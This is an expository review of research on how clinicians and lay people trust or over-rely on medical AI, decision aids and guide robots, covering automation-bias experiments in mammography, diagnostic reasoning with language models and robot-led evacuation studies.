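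People's trust in an algorithm also depends on whose judgement they compare it with. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between the algorithm and their own estimate. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. When the alternative is another person's advice, that person's expertise matters. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, gave participants a simulated X-ray task with support from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. This ordering fits much of the earlier evidence, since Logg's human advisers were other participants and Gaube's was an experienced radiologist. In the wrist clinic, a junior physician might prefer the software's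 opinion to another junior's and a hand surgeon's opinion to both.

Whether people prefer AI also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, explains the conflicting results by two conditions. People must think the AI is more capable than a human at the task, and they must think the task does not require attention to their individual circumstances. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people prefer AI only if both conditions hold, and otherwise prefer humans. A physician might think measuring a bone angle meets both conditions, while a patient might not think the same of deciding whether to have an operation.

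On average, people respond slightly less favourably to AI than to a human alternative. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found a small average difference of 0.21 standard deviations in favour of the human. The paper describes resistance to AI as strongly dependent on context, changing quickly, and often an artefact of how researchers study it. The average is therefore a weak guide to how people will respond to a particular device on a particular ward.

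### Expecting a perfect machine

In the early 2000s, the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues proposed that people hold a *perfect automation schema*, an expectation that machines work almost without error. This expectation would explain why people over-trust machines and why their trust falls steeply when a machine makes a mistake. People already know that humans make mistakes, so a colleague's mistake has little effect on their trust.

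A worked example shows why the fall can be so steep. Suppose a physician thinks there is a 95% chance that the wrist software is sound and right on 99.9% of films, and a 5% chance that it is faulty and right on 80%. The physician then expects it to be right about 99% of the time. Sound software would almost never err, so after one visible error the software is far more likely to be faulty. By Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), its expected accuracy drops to about 82%. If the physician instead thinks there is a 95% chance that a colleague is competent and right on 92% of films, and a 5% chance that the colleague is poor and right on 80%, one error lowers the colleague's expected accuracy only from 91.4% to 90.6%.

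If the software is right on 95% of films, the physician over-trusted it before the error and under-trusts it afterwards. The physician's updating is sound in both cases, but it started from the mistaken assumption that a good program never errs.

The confidence ratings from the 2015 studies partly fit this account. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts gave ratings of 2.49 and 2.60, so confidence in the model had fallen to about the same level as confidence in the human. But most people who were equally confident in both still chose the human, so lost confidence does not explain all of the aversion.

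More recent experiments have not found the schema. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) tested for it in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, using loan decisions, simulated X-rays and a simulated chemical plant. In each task, participants worked with an AI, a "decision support system" or a human expert, and half of them saw the adviser make an obvious error. In the X-ray task, average trust was 83 for the human, 70 for the decision support system and 66 for the AI. The error lowered trust in all three by similar amounts. In the 2023 experiment, too, people forgave the AI's failures as readily as the humans'. Rieger and colleagues suggested that people now hold an *imperfect* automation schema.

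It isn't clear why the results changed. People may have lost faith in machines as they used AI and saw it fail, but the newer experiments also used different tasks and presented the human as an expert. Some users probably expect near-perfection from some devices, but designers can't assume that everyone does. Many people make too little use of good aids. Participants in the 2022 X-ray task estimated their adviser's reliability at 77% when it was actually 90% or 100%. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) builds on evidence that users of diagnostic aids fall short of the best possible performance because they rely on the aids too little. In its experiment, 127 people used the aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful.

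All of this concerns errors that people can see. People can keep expecting too much of a device for as long as its errors stay hidden. If a patient whose fracture the software missed returns two weeks later with a painful wrist, the physician may start to dismiss the software's correct labels.

### What raises trust without raising accuracy

Some features of a device could make people trust it more although they do nothing for its output. The evidence for them is uneven.

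Experiments, mostly outside medicine, suggest that people trust machines more when they have **human-like features**. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* (2020) cites a study in which people trusted an autonomous vehicle to perform more competently as it gained such features. It also cites evidence that these features make trust more resilient. In a medical robot, resilient trust would have drawbacks as well as benefits, because a user who forgives errors easily is also slower to learn where the robot is weak. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) reported on a study of financial advice in which people were far more willing to take advice from a romantic partner than from an AI program, but simple human-like touches could close the gap in trust. Experiments on emergency evacuation have directly tested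 a separate question, whether people will follow a robot after watching it fail.

The argument that **fluent language** leads people to over-trust AI is based on examples. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain, in a patient with HIV. The plan was detailed and well organised, but it contained two dangerous errors. It started HIV drugs too early, which a randomised trial had shown to increase deaths, and relied on drugs to lower the pressure in the skull when the patient needed fluid drained. When the physicians pasted the plan into GPT-4, a newer model, the response endorsed it.

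Schwartz and colleagues warned that non-experts could easily overlook such errors because the writing was authoritative. They added that training might encourage this style, because people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident ones and the model learns to produce more of them. The warning about non-experts is plausible, but it is conjecture, since no reader in the example saw the same errors in clumsier prose. Both models are long out of date, so the example can't show how often current systems make such mistakes, though the concern about style would still apply to any that remain.

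The idea that **displayed precision** increases trust is also conjecture. An ultrasound machine may report that the heart ejects 52.3% of the blood in its main pumping chamber with each beat, and the decimal place suggests a precision that the measurement may not have. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, calls errors in automatic measurements "numeric, plausible-looking, and therefore dangerous", but gives no data on whether an extra digit makes sonographers trust a measurement more. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred advice that indicated its uncertainty, so an exact figure may not always be more persuasive.

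Researchers have tested **the label "AI"** most directly, and it does not reliably raise trust. In the 2022 experiments, people trusted an "artificial intelligence" no more than a "decision support system" in any of the three tasks. Radiologists rated AI-labelled advice lower in one of Gaube's experiments and felt more confident with it in the other. These results give little reason to expect clinicians to defer more to a product because its name includes "AI".

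The idea that **regulatory clearance** inflates trust is also still a conjecture. Regulators clear a device for particular uses, but a user could easily take clearance as a guarantee for everything it does. Elnaeem describes the study behind Caption Guidance, the heart ultrasound software mentioned earlier, in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the size of the left ventricle, but only 57.5% for the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. A nurse who knew only that the FDA had authorised the software could over-trust it for the vein. To test the effect of clearance, researchers would have to show people the same device with and without a statement that a regulator had cleared it. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, both sources came with a claim of expert-level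 performance, which may have reassured physicians similarly, but its effect is unknown because every participant read it.

### Patients and carers

Clinicians can at least check an AI's reading against the image, but a patient using an app to assess a mole, or a parent using a home monitor, usually has no independent way to tell whether the output is right. Checking is pointless when it has almost no chance of catching an error, however unreliable the device, so their only real decision is whether to use the device at all. They have little to base that decision on except a doctor's recommendation, the device's reputation and how it presents its results.

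Gaube's 2021 results hint that the ability to judge advice drops quickly as training decreases. Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while physicians from other specialties rated it only 0.4 points lower, despite having medical degrees. People with no medical training would presumably distinguish the two even less well, although the experiment did not include any.

Many people prefer human advice when researchers ask them to choose. Logg and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. MIT Sloan (2025) uses skin cancer diagnosis to illustrate that people can be reluctant to rely on AI even if it is more accurate. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers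 Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people strongly preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but considered AI advice equally valid when they were only bystanders. Surveys that ask the public to judge medical AI in the abstract may therefore overestimate how willing patients are to follow it.

People do not always prefer a human to an algorithm. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 study of choices across many settings, found that people divided about equally between the two, and that a significant number moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it. In their 2022 experiments, Rieger and colleagues also asked participants who they would want to assess them. Participants had trusted the human expert most as a co-worker on the X-ray task, but they were more willing to be assessed by a decision support system alone than by a human alone. The researchers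 guessed that people expect a machine to judge them more impartially.

A general preference for doctors does little to protect people who already depend on a device, because they may have to rely on it when no doctor is available, as with an insulin pump at three in the morning.

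## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

Clinicians can usually check a device's output themselves, but the question of how often they catch its errors predates machine learning. Electrocardiographs have printed their own interpretations of tracings for decades. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, date the first paper on diagnosing disease from radiographs by computer to the 1960s, and computer-aided detection in mammography to the 1980s. Several studies found that introducing these detection aids could make radiologists perform worse, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

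A detection aid marks places on an image for the radiologist to look at. Many newer systems also propose a conclusion, which a busy radiologist can simply adopt. Most of the recent experiments test what happens when that conclusion is wrong.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

Sánchez considers *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Low categories mean normal or benign findings, and high ones mean suspected cancer. The category largely determines whether a woman returns to routine screening, comes back early for another image or has a biopsy.

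The researchers chose which category to suggest for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system. The program looked like a real product, with a screen for loading the mammogram and a heat map that the radiologists could switch on and off. It suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

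| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A typical inexperienced reader correctly rated two or three of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, and a typical very experienced reader correctly rated five or six. The very experienced readers, who had more than 15 years of experience on average according to RSNA, got fewer than half right. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, scoring 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

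The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the advice was right, so the difference in their skill showed only when it was wrong. A department that audited only cases where the advice was right would conclude that its newest radiologists read mammograms about as well as its most senior ones.

Inexperienced readers were correct on 19.8% of the mammograms where the AI's advice was wrong, but they did not necessarily follow the AI on the other 80.2%. Some may have chosen a different wrong category, and some would have made the same mistake without the AI. BI-RADS has several categories, and neighbouring ones can be hard to tell apart, so readers can be slightly wrong in more ways than on a yes-or-no question.

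### How much of the fall is harm?

The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, and neither condition shows what the radiologists would have done by themselves. Let *R* be their accuracy with right advice, *W* their accuracy with wrong advice, and *U* their accuracy on the same cases with no advice at all. Then

R − W = (R − U) + (U − W)

The first bracket is the benefit of good advice, and the second is the harm of bad advice. For inexperienced readers, *R* − *W* was about 60 percentage points. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, bad advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points and good advice raised it by 20. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, bad advice lowered it by 20 points and good advice raised it by 40. Researchers need readings of the same cases without the device to measure the harm.

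Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's trade-press report on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when the AI had not marked them.

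These were omission errors, made when the AI marked nothing rather than when it suggested a wrong conclusion. The readers spent less time looking at the unmarked areas, as Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model predicts. The 32-point fall counts as harm as defined above because it is measured against the same readers' unaided readings. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

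False alarms from AI can also sway people reading scans, at least inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on 20 brain scans, once without AI and once with it. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless variations, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

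Wrong advice did not sway the very experienced readers in that study, while those in the mammography experiment did far worse with wrong advice than with right. Chance could explain much of the difference, because the first study had 30 readings per group and the mammography experiment had only five very experienced radiologists. The tasks also differed. A specialist who knows the usual variations of the brain's arteries can recognise one at a glance when the AI marks it, but radiologists have no comparable test for whether a breast finding belongs in category 3 or 4.

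### Heat maps and yes-or-no answers

Rainey and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice step by step and found it was much smaller. They recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers for an online study of arm and hand X-rays. Each participant saw three examinations, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first judged whether an image showed any abnormality. They judged again after seeing a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. They made their final decision after seeing the AI's verdict, abnormal or not, and its confidence as a percentage.

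The errors in this study were the neural network's own, not planted by the researchers. They had trained the network on a large public collection of X-rays, and it had done well on test images from that collection. On X-rays from an Australian hospital, it was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. In one error, it missed an abnormality with 99.3% confidence.

The table gives the participants' accuracy on the nine examinations that the AI got wrong.

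| | Alone | After the heat map | After the AI's verdict | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% | −4.3 |
| Everyone | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | −4.8 |

When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points overall, 13.0 for students and 14.7 for radiographers. Students gained about as much as radiographers from correct advice but lost more than twice as much from wrong advice. Students also said more often that the AI had changed their minds (32.7% of the time, against 19.3% for radiographers). The gain from correct advice was statistically significant, but the losses from wrong advice were not, so their exact size is uncertain.

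On examinations that showed an abnormality, the heat map alone made participants significantly less accurate, and their accuracy recovered only when they saw the AI's result. A heat map shows which parts of the image influenced the result but not the result itself, so participants may have read a faint or misplaced patch as a sign that nothing was wrong.

One likely reason the harm was so much smaller than in the eye-tracking study is that participants committed to an answer before they saw any output, so following the AI meant changing their minds. The AI was also visibly poor, and after only three examinations average trust in it fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Participants were right only about half the time before any AI feedback, which left fewer correct answers for the AI to overturn. Viewing conditions probably lowered their accuracy,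 as 43% used a mobile phone.

The study recorded each person's opinion before showing them the AI's advice, as the stricter definition of over-reliance requires. However, the published changes are net figures, so the number of people who followed bad advice may be higher than the net change. If 15 people in 100 switched from right to wrong and five switched from wrong to right, the table would show a fall of ten points.

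### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

The radiologists in these experiments never learned whether their readings were correct. Clinicians who treat patients often find out how those patients fared, which should give them a chance to discover that a device is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do, in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were practising physicians.

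The physicians imagined treating an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 patients, 30 of whom an AI had classified as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The classification was wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated how well the drug worked in each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

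In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups of physicians. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
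| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the false label kept some patients from getting a useful drug. If physicians had treated both groups alike, about ten more of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients would have received it, and about five more would have recovered. In the second experiment, the drug was useless, and the false label mostly affected which patients received it.

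The physicians' own decisions helped hide the error. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" would recover, but only about 14 of the 30 labeled "low sensitivity", because fewer of them got the drug. The AI would have seemed correct to a physician who kept a rough count of recoveries under each label. To detect the error, physicians had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were 70% in both groups.

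Even a physician who counted every outcome correctly would have had limited evidence. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the observed recovery rates can easily differ by 25 percentage points by chance, even if the true rates are identical. Someone who began reasonably confident in the AI had no decisive reason to lose that confidence after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from the evidence, which seems a little harsh for the first experiment.

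It is fairer for the second. By chance, the useless drug would have looked harmful about as often as it looked helpful, so physicians who judged by outcomes alone should have rated it near zero on average. But people commonly overrate a useless treatment when they give it often and most patients recover anyway, with or without an AI involved. The classification accounts for only part of the error, the 20-point difference between the two groups of patients.

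It isn't clear that the AI itself made the difference. The researchers had earlier run a similar task with anonymous internet users, without saying that the classification came from an AI, and found the same pattern. Neither of the new experiments had a comparison group of physicians who saw no labels, or one who saw labels from a human specialist. In the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how they treated patients. What Gaube's radiologists said about the AI was also a poor guide to how they used it.

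Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the classification. They did not know the disease, so they had no medical knowledge to check the label against, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. In practice, a protocol that assigns patients to groups usually rests on far more data than one physician will ever see, so clinicians who overrode it after a few dozen patients would often be wrong.

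### Language models

A language model can give reasons for its diagnosis, which physicians can check but which may also persuade them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers critically.

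Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored each participant's possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the participant was in.

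The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, while the group whose recommendations contained errors averaged 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The 11.6-point difference probably understates how far scores fell in the three flawed cases. If the averages cover all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three sound ones, the second group would have scored about 23 points lower on the flawed ones. If the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT were unaffected, the fall among those who did would be about 33 points. These rough estimates are in the same range as the fall in the eye-tracking study.

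The trial shows that it matters whether a language model's advice is right, but not whether these physicians would have been better off without the model, because the control group had good AI advice. Physicians working alone might have scored 80%, in which case the errors did real harm. They might equally have scored 73%, in which case the flawed recommendations did no harm overall and the whole difference between the groups came from the help the control group received.

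As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show how untrained physicians would have fared. The training did not fully prevent these physicians from following wrong advice, but it may have made them less likely to do so. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of 72 physicians with similar training, tested a prompt to scrutinise the advice.

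An AI's wrong risk estimate can mislead physicians, just as a wrong argument can. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each including an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. About half of the estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. For each case, the residents chose between routine screening, early follow-up, further imaging and biopsy.

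Early-stage residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cases that described a cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the AI put the risk too low. For residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, a wrong estimate made almost no difference to accuracy (90.7% against 89.3%). Their median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 to 1 when it was wrong, while early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

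The early-stage residents' loss of confidence shows that many of them doubted the wrong estimates, but they often acted on those estimates anyway because they knew too little to decide what to do instead. This would mean that they over-relied on the machine while over-trusting it only modestly.

### Commercial systems and their own errors

The breast-imaging experiments described so far used invented advice or test sets with many AI errors. Two others tested commercial products on cases that researchers had not selected for the product's mistakes, and their results were mixed but less alarming.

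In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three breast radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists worked in pairs, as is usual in Swedish screening. They read the mammograms first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with Lunit's Insight MMG. With the AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly did not recall) rose from 67% to 86%.

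With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Nearly all the changes in individual readings went from positive to negative. One reader position made 66 such changes and the other 102, of which 62% and 69% were correct. So when the AI led these radiologists to drop a suspicion, it was wrong about a third of the time.

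The radiologists deferred to the AI mostly on findings they had considered only mildly suspicious, and rarely when they saw several signs of cancer together. They dismissed subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the breast tissue, more readily than clusters of calcium. This is a roughly sensible way to use a second opinion, but it makes the less obvious cancers the most likely to be missed. The average reading time also fell from 21 to 13 seconds, which left less time to notice an AI error.

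Residents who used another product changed their minds less often. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents classified 223 breasts without help. Four weeks later, they reconsidered their classifications using BreastView, a system made by Gleamer, with their earlier answers visible. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), moving it up 125 times and down 91 times. Of the breasts that two expert radiologists judged suspicious, the residents classified 72.0% as suspicious without BreastView and 82.3% with it.

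In that study, the AI worsened residents' classifications in at most 9.7% of all readings, and the true figure must be lower because many of the changes were improvements. This figure does not measure how often residents followed the AI when it was wrong, since the AI may have been wrong in only a small part of the readings. The residents could also see their first answer, and people tend to stick to a judgement they have already recorded.

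The best evidence from routine care concerns outcomes, so it shows only indirectly how radiologists responded to wrong AI output. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with nearly 106,000 women, cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI-supported reading (1.55 per 1,000 women) than with the standard two readers (1.76). If radiologists had regularly trusted the AI when it missed cancers they would otherwise have found, the rate should have been higher with AI. Some may still have done so, because extra cancers found with the AI's help could have offset the ones missed.

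### How the designs shape the estimates

The experiments disagree about the size of the effect partly because they measured different things.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Comparison | Change with wrong advice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 cases | Right advice | −60 (inexperienced) to −37 (very experienced) |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half | Right advice | −32 (early-stage) and −1 (advanced) |
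| Trial in Pakistan | 3 of 6 cases | A group with unaltered advice | −12, averaged over all cases |
| Eye-tracking study | High by design | The same readers without AI | −32 |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 cases | The same people's first answers | −10 (students) and −4 (radiographers) |

Only the last two rows measure harm as *U* − *W*. The other rows combine the effect of bad advice with the loss of good advice, so reading them as a comparison with unaided work overstates the harm.

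In every row, the advice was wrong far more often than it should be in a product fit for clinical use. Frequent errors make people wary, as the fall in trust among Rainey's participants suggests. A clinician who has seen a device succeed for months might therefore follow its rare wrong advice more readily than these participants did. The difference may be small, since the failure rate had little effect in the flight simulations.

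The high error rates in experiments, however, exaggerate the number of patients affected. Suppose wrong output lowers accuracy by 32 percentage points. A device that is wrong in 30% of cases would then cause 96 additional errors per 1,000 patients, while one that is wrong in 2% would cause about six. Clinicians may follow a larger share of wrong outputs in practice than in an experiment, and the device may still cause far fewer mistakes.

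Studies that use planted errors probably exaggerate the harm that wrong AI advice does in image reading. When researchers attach a wrong category to an ordinary mammogram, the reader often has enough evidence to get it right alone, so following the AI can reduce accuracy a lot. Real systems presumably make many of their errors on faint or unusual findings. If a reader would have found only 30% of such cancers unaided, relying on the AI can lower that rate by at most 30 percentage points. But real AI errors don't always fall on cases that people find hard. In Rainey's study, participants working alone did better on the examinations that the real AI got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%).

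Studies that use written cases could underestimate how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice. The researchers decide how obvious an inserted error is, and an error that contradicts the facts of the case is easier to catch than one that fits most of them. Participants in the Pakistani trial also knew from their course that language models make mistakes, and they only had to compare a page of advice with a page of facts.

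Written cases also remove most of what clinicians normally use to check advice. The physicians treating "Lyndsay syndrome" had only a label and an outcome. They could not take a history, examine a patient or ask a colleague. The radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study could not see a woman's earlier mammograms, which in a clinic can show that a suspicious area has not changed for years. With fewer ways to catch an error, people would follow wrong advice more often than they do at work.

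But most of the clinicians in these experiments had one task and no interruptions, without the competing tasks that produced complacency in the flight simulations. A radiologist on call who is also answering the phone may check the AI's advice less carefully than one who has set aside an hour for an experiment. The experiments probably underestimate over-reliance in this respect.

None of the experiments that planted errors put patients at risk, so some participants may have taken less care than they would in practice, which would inflate the estimates. Others may have taken more care because they knew their answers were being scored, which would lower the estimates.

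There is some evidence of how much being tested can change the way radiologists read scans. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared their results with the decisions other radiologists had made about the same mammograms years earlier, during routine screening. Those radiologists had found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists, before they saw any AI output, found 81% and cleared 67%. Nobody had told them that half the women had cancer, but the researchers think they gradually realised it and became more suspicious. Being in a study and the change of readers together raised sensitivity by 20 percentage points, while adding the AI lowered it by six.

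## Do people follow robots that have shown faults?

The clinicians in those experiments checked on-screen advice against an image or a written case. Someone following a robot often has less to check its directions against, and may have to decide while walking. The closest tests of what people do after seeing a robot fail are mock evacuations, in which the robot guides them out of a building after an alarm.

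### The Georgia Tech evacuation

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested 26 people, most of them students. Participants knew that the researchers wanted to see how well a robot could guide people to a room, but not that there would be an emergency. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure:

1. A wheeled robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led each participant to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it.
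2. For 13 participants, the robot went straight there. For the other 13, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.
3. The participant filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.
4. When the participant opened the door, the robot stood in the smoke, lit with red lights, and its arms pointed towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway through which the participant had come in.

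All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

The researchers then tested 16 more participants to find a fault that would stop people from following the robot. For several, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six others, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. According to Gizmodo, two of the six squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

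In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reported that overall, 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. The main experiment and the dark room account for 32 participants. The other ten met a broken or immobile robot, and nine of them followed its directions.

### Was it over-trust?

In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit during the emergency, so following it was correct adherence, judged by its outcome. Gizmodo noted that participants might have assumed the robot was programmed to choose the best exit, for instance because the fire was near the door they had come in by. Only the six people sent to the dark room received plainly bad directions, and two of them obeyed. With so few people, the true share who would obey could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

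The robot's earlier fault also concerned a different job. A person could reasonably think that a machine built for emergencies is bad at finding conference rooms but knows where the exits are. Lee and See would call this functional specificity, a feature of well-calibrated trust. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, however, the researchers call it concerning that people believed in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail at a related task. Their concern is reasonable, since finding a room and finding an exit both depend on knowing where one is in the building, but participants had no way of knowing how the robot worked.

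Participants may not have thought they were in danger. Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that they gave the emergency low scores for realism. If a wrong turn would do almost no harm, checking the robot isn't worth the effort, however unreliable it is. The researchers also suggested that people might have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

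*The Development of Overtrust* proposes almost the opposite explanation, that real danger may increase trust in a faulty robot, partly because people in danger want to hand over responsibility for the decision. The low realism scores count against this explanation, although according to the slides, the alarm also left people noticeably more confused.

According to the same slides, most participants missed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. They therefore did not weigh the sign against the robot, and their behaviour resembles the loss of attention in the flight simulations more than a considered judgement that the robot knew best. The researchers surmised that participants saw the robot as an "authority figure", an impression its label and lights would have encouraged. But they did not compare the robot with a human guide or an illuminated arrow, so the result does not show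 that people defer to robots in particular.

The sample is too small to show that the earlier fault made no difference. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 people followed it. Everyone also followed the robot that had made no mistake, so the experiment could not detect a loss of trust too slight to change anyone's decision.

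### Crowds and exit signs

The team had expected many people to refuse to follow the robot because that is what happened in their online simulations. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a simulated robot led people through a virtual office to a meeting room. An alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. In the emergency, 71% of people followed the robot if it had taken a direct route to the meeting room, compared with 24% if it had taken a detour through another room.

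Wagner's group later added other evacuees to its experiments. Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, recruited 480 people online and divided them equally among eight conditions. In half the conditions, one robot led the participant all the way to an exit. In the others, robots stood at junctions and pointed the way to the next one. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The table shows the share who followed the robot.

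| | No crowd, no earlier mistake | No crowd, earlier mistake | Crowd, no earlier mistake | Crowd, earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot leads the way | 75% | 60% | 45% | 12% |
| Stationary robots point the way | 27% | 19% | 2% | 3% |

Without a crowd, the earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the leading robot by 15 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 60 people in each condition. With a crowd, the reduction was 33 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The mistake seems to have deterred people from following the robot mainly when they had someone else to follow. When there was both a crowd and an earlier mistake, 78% followed the crowd.

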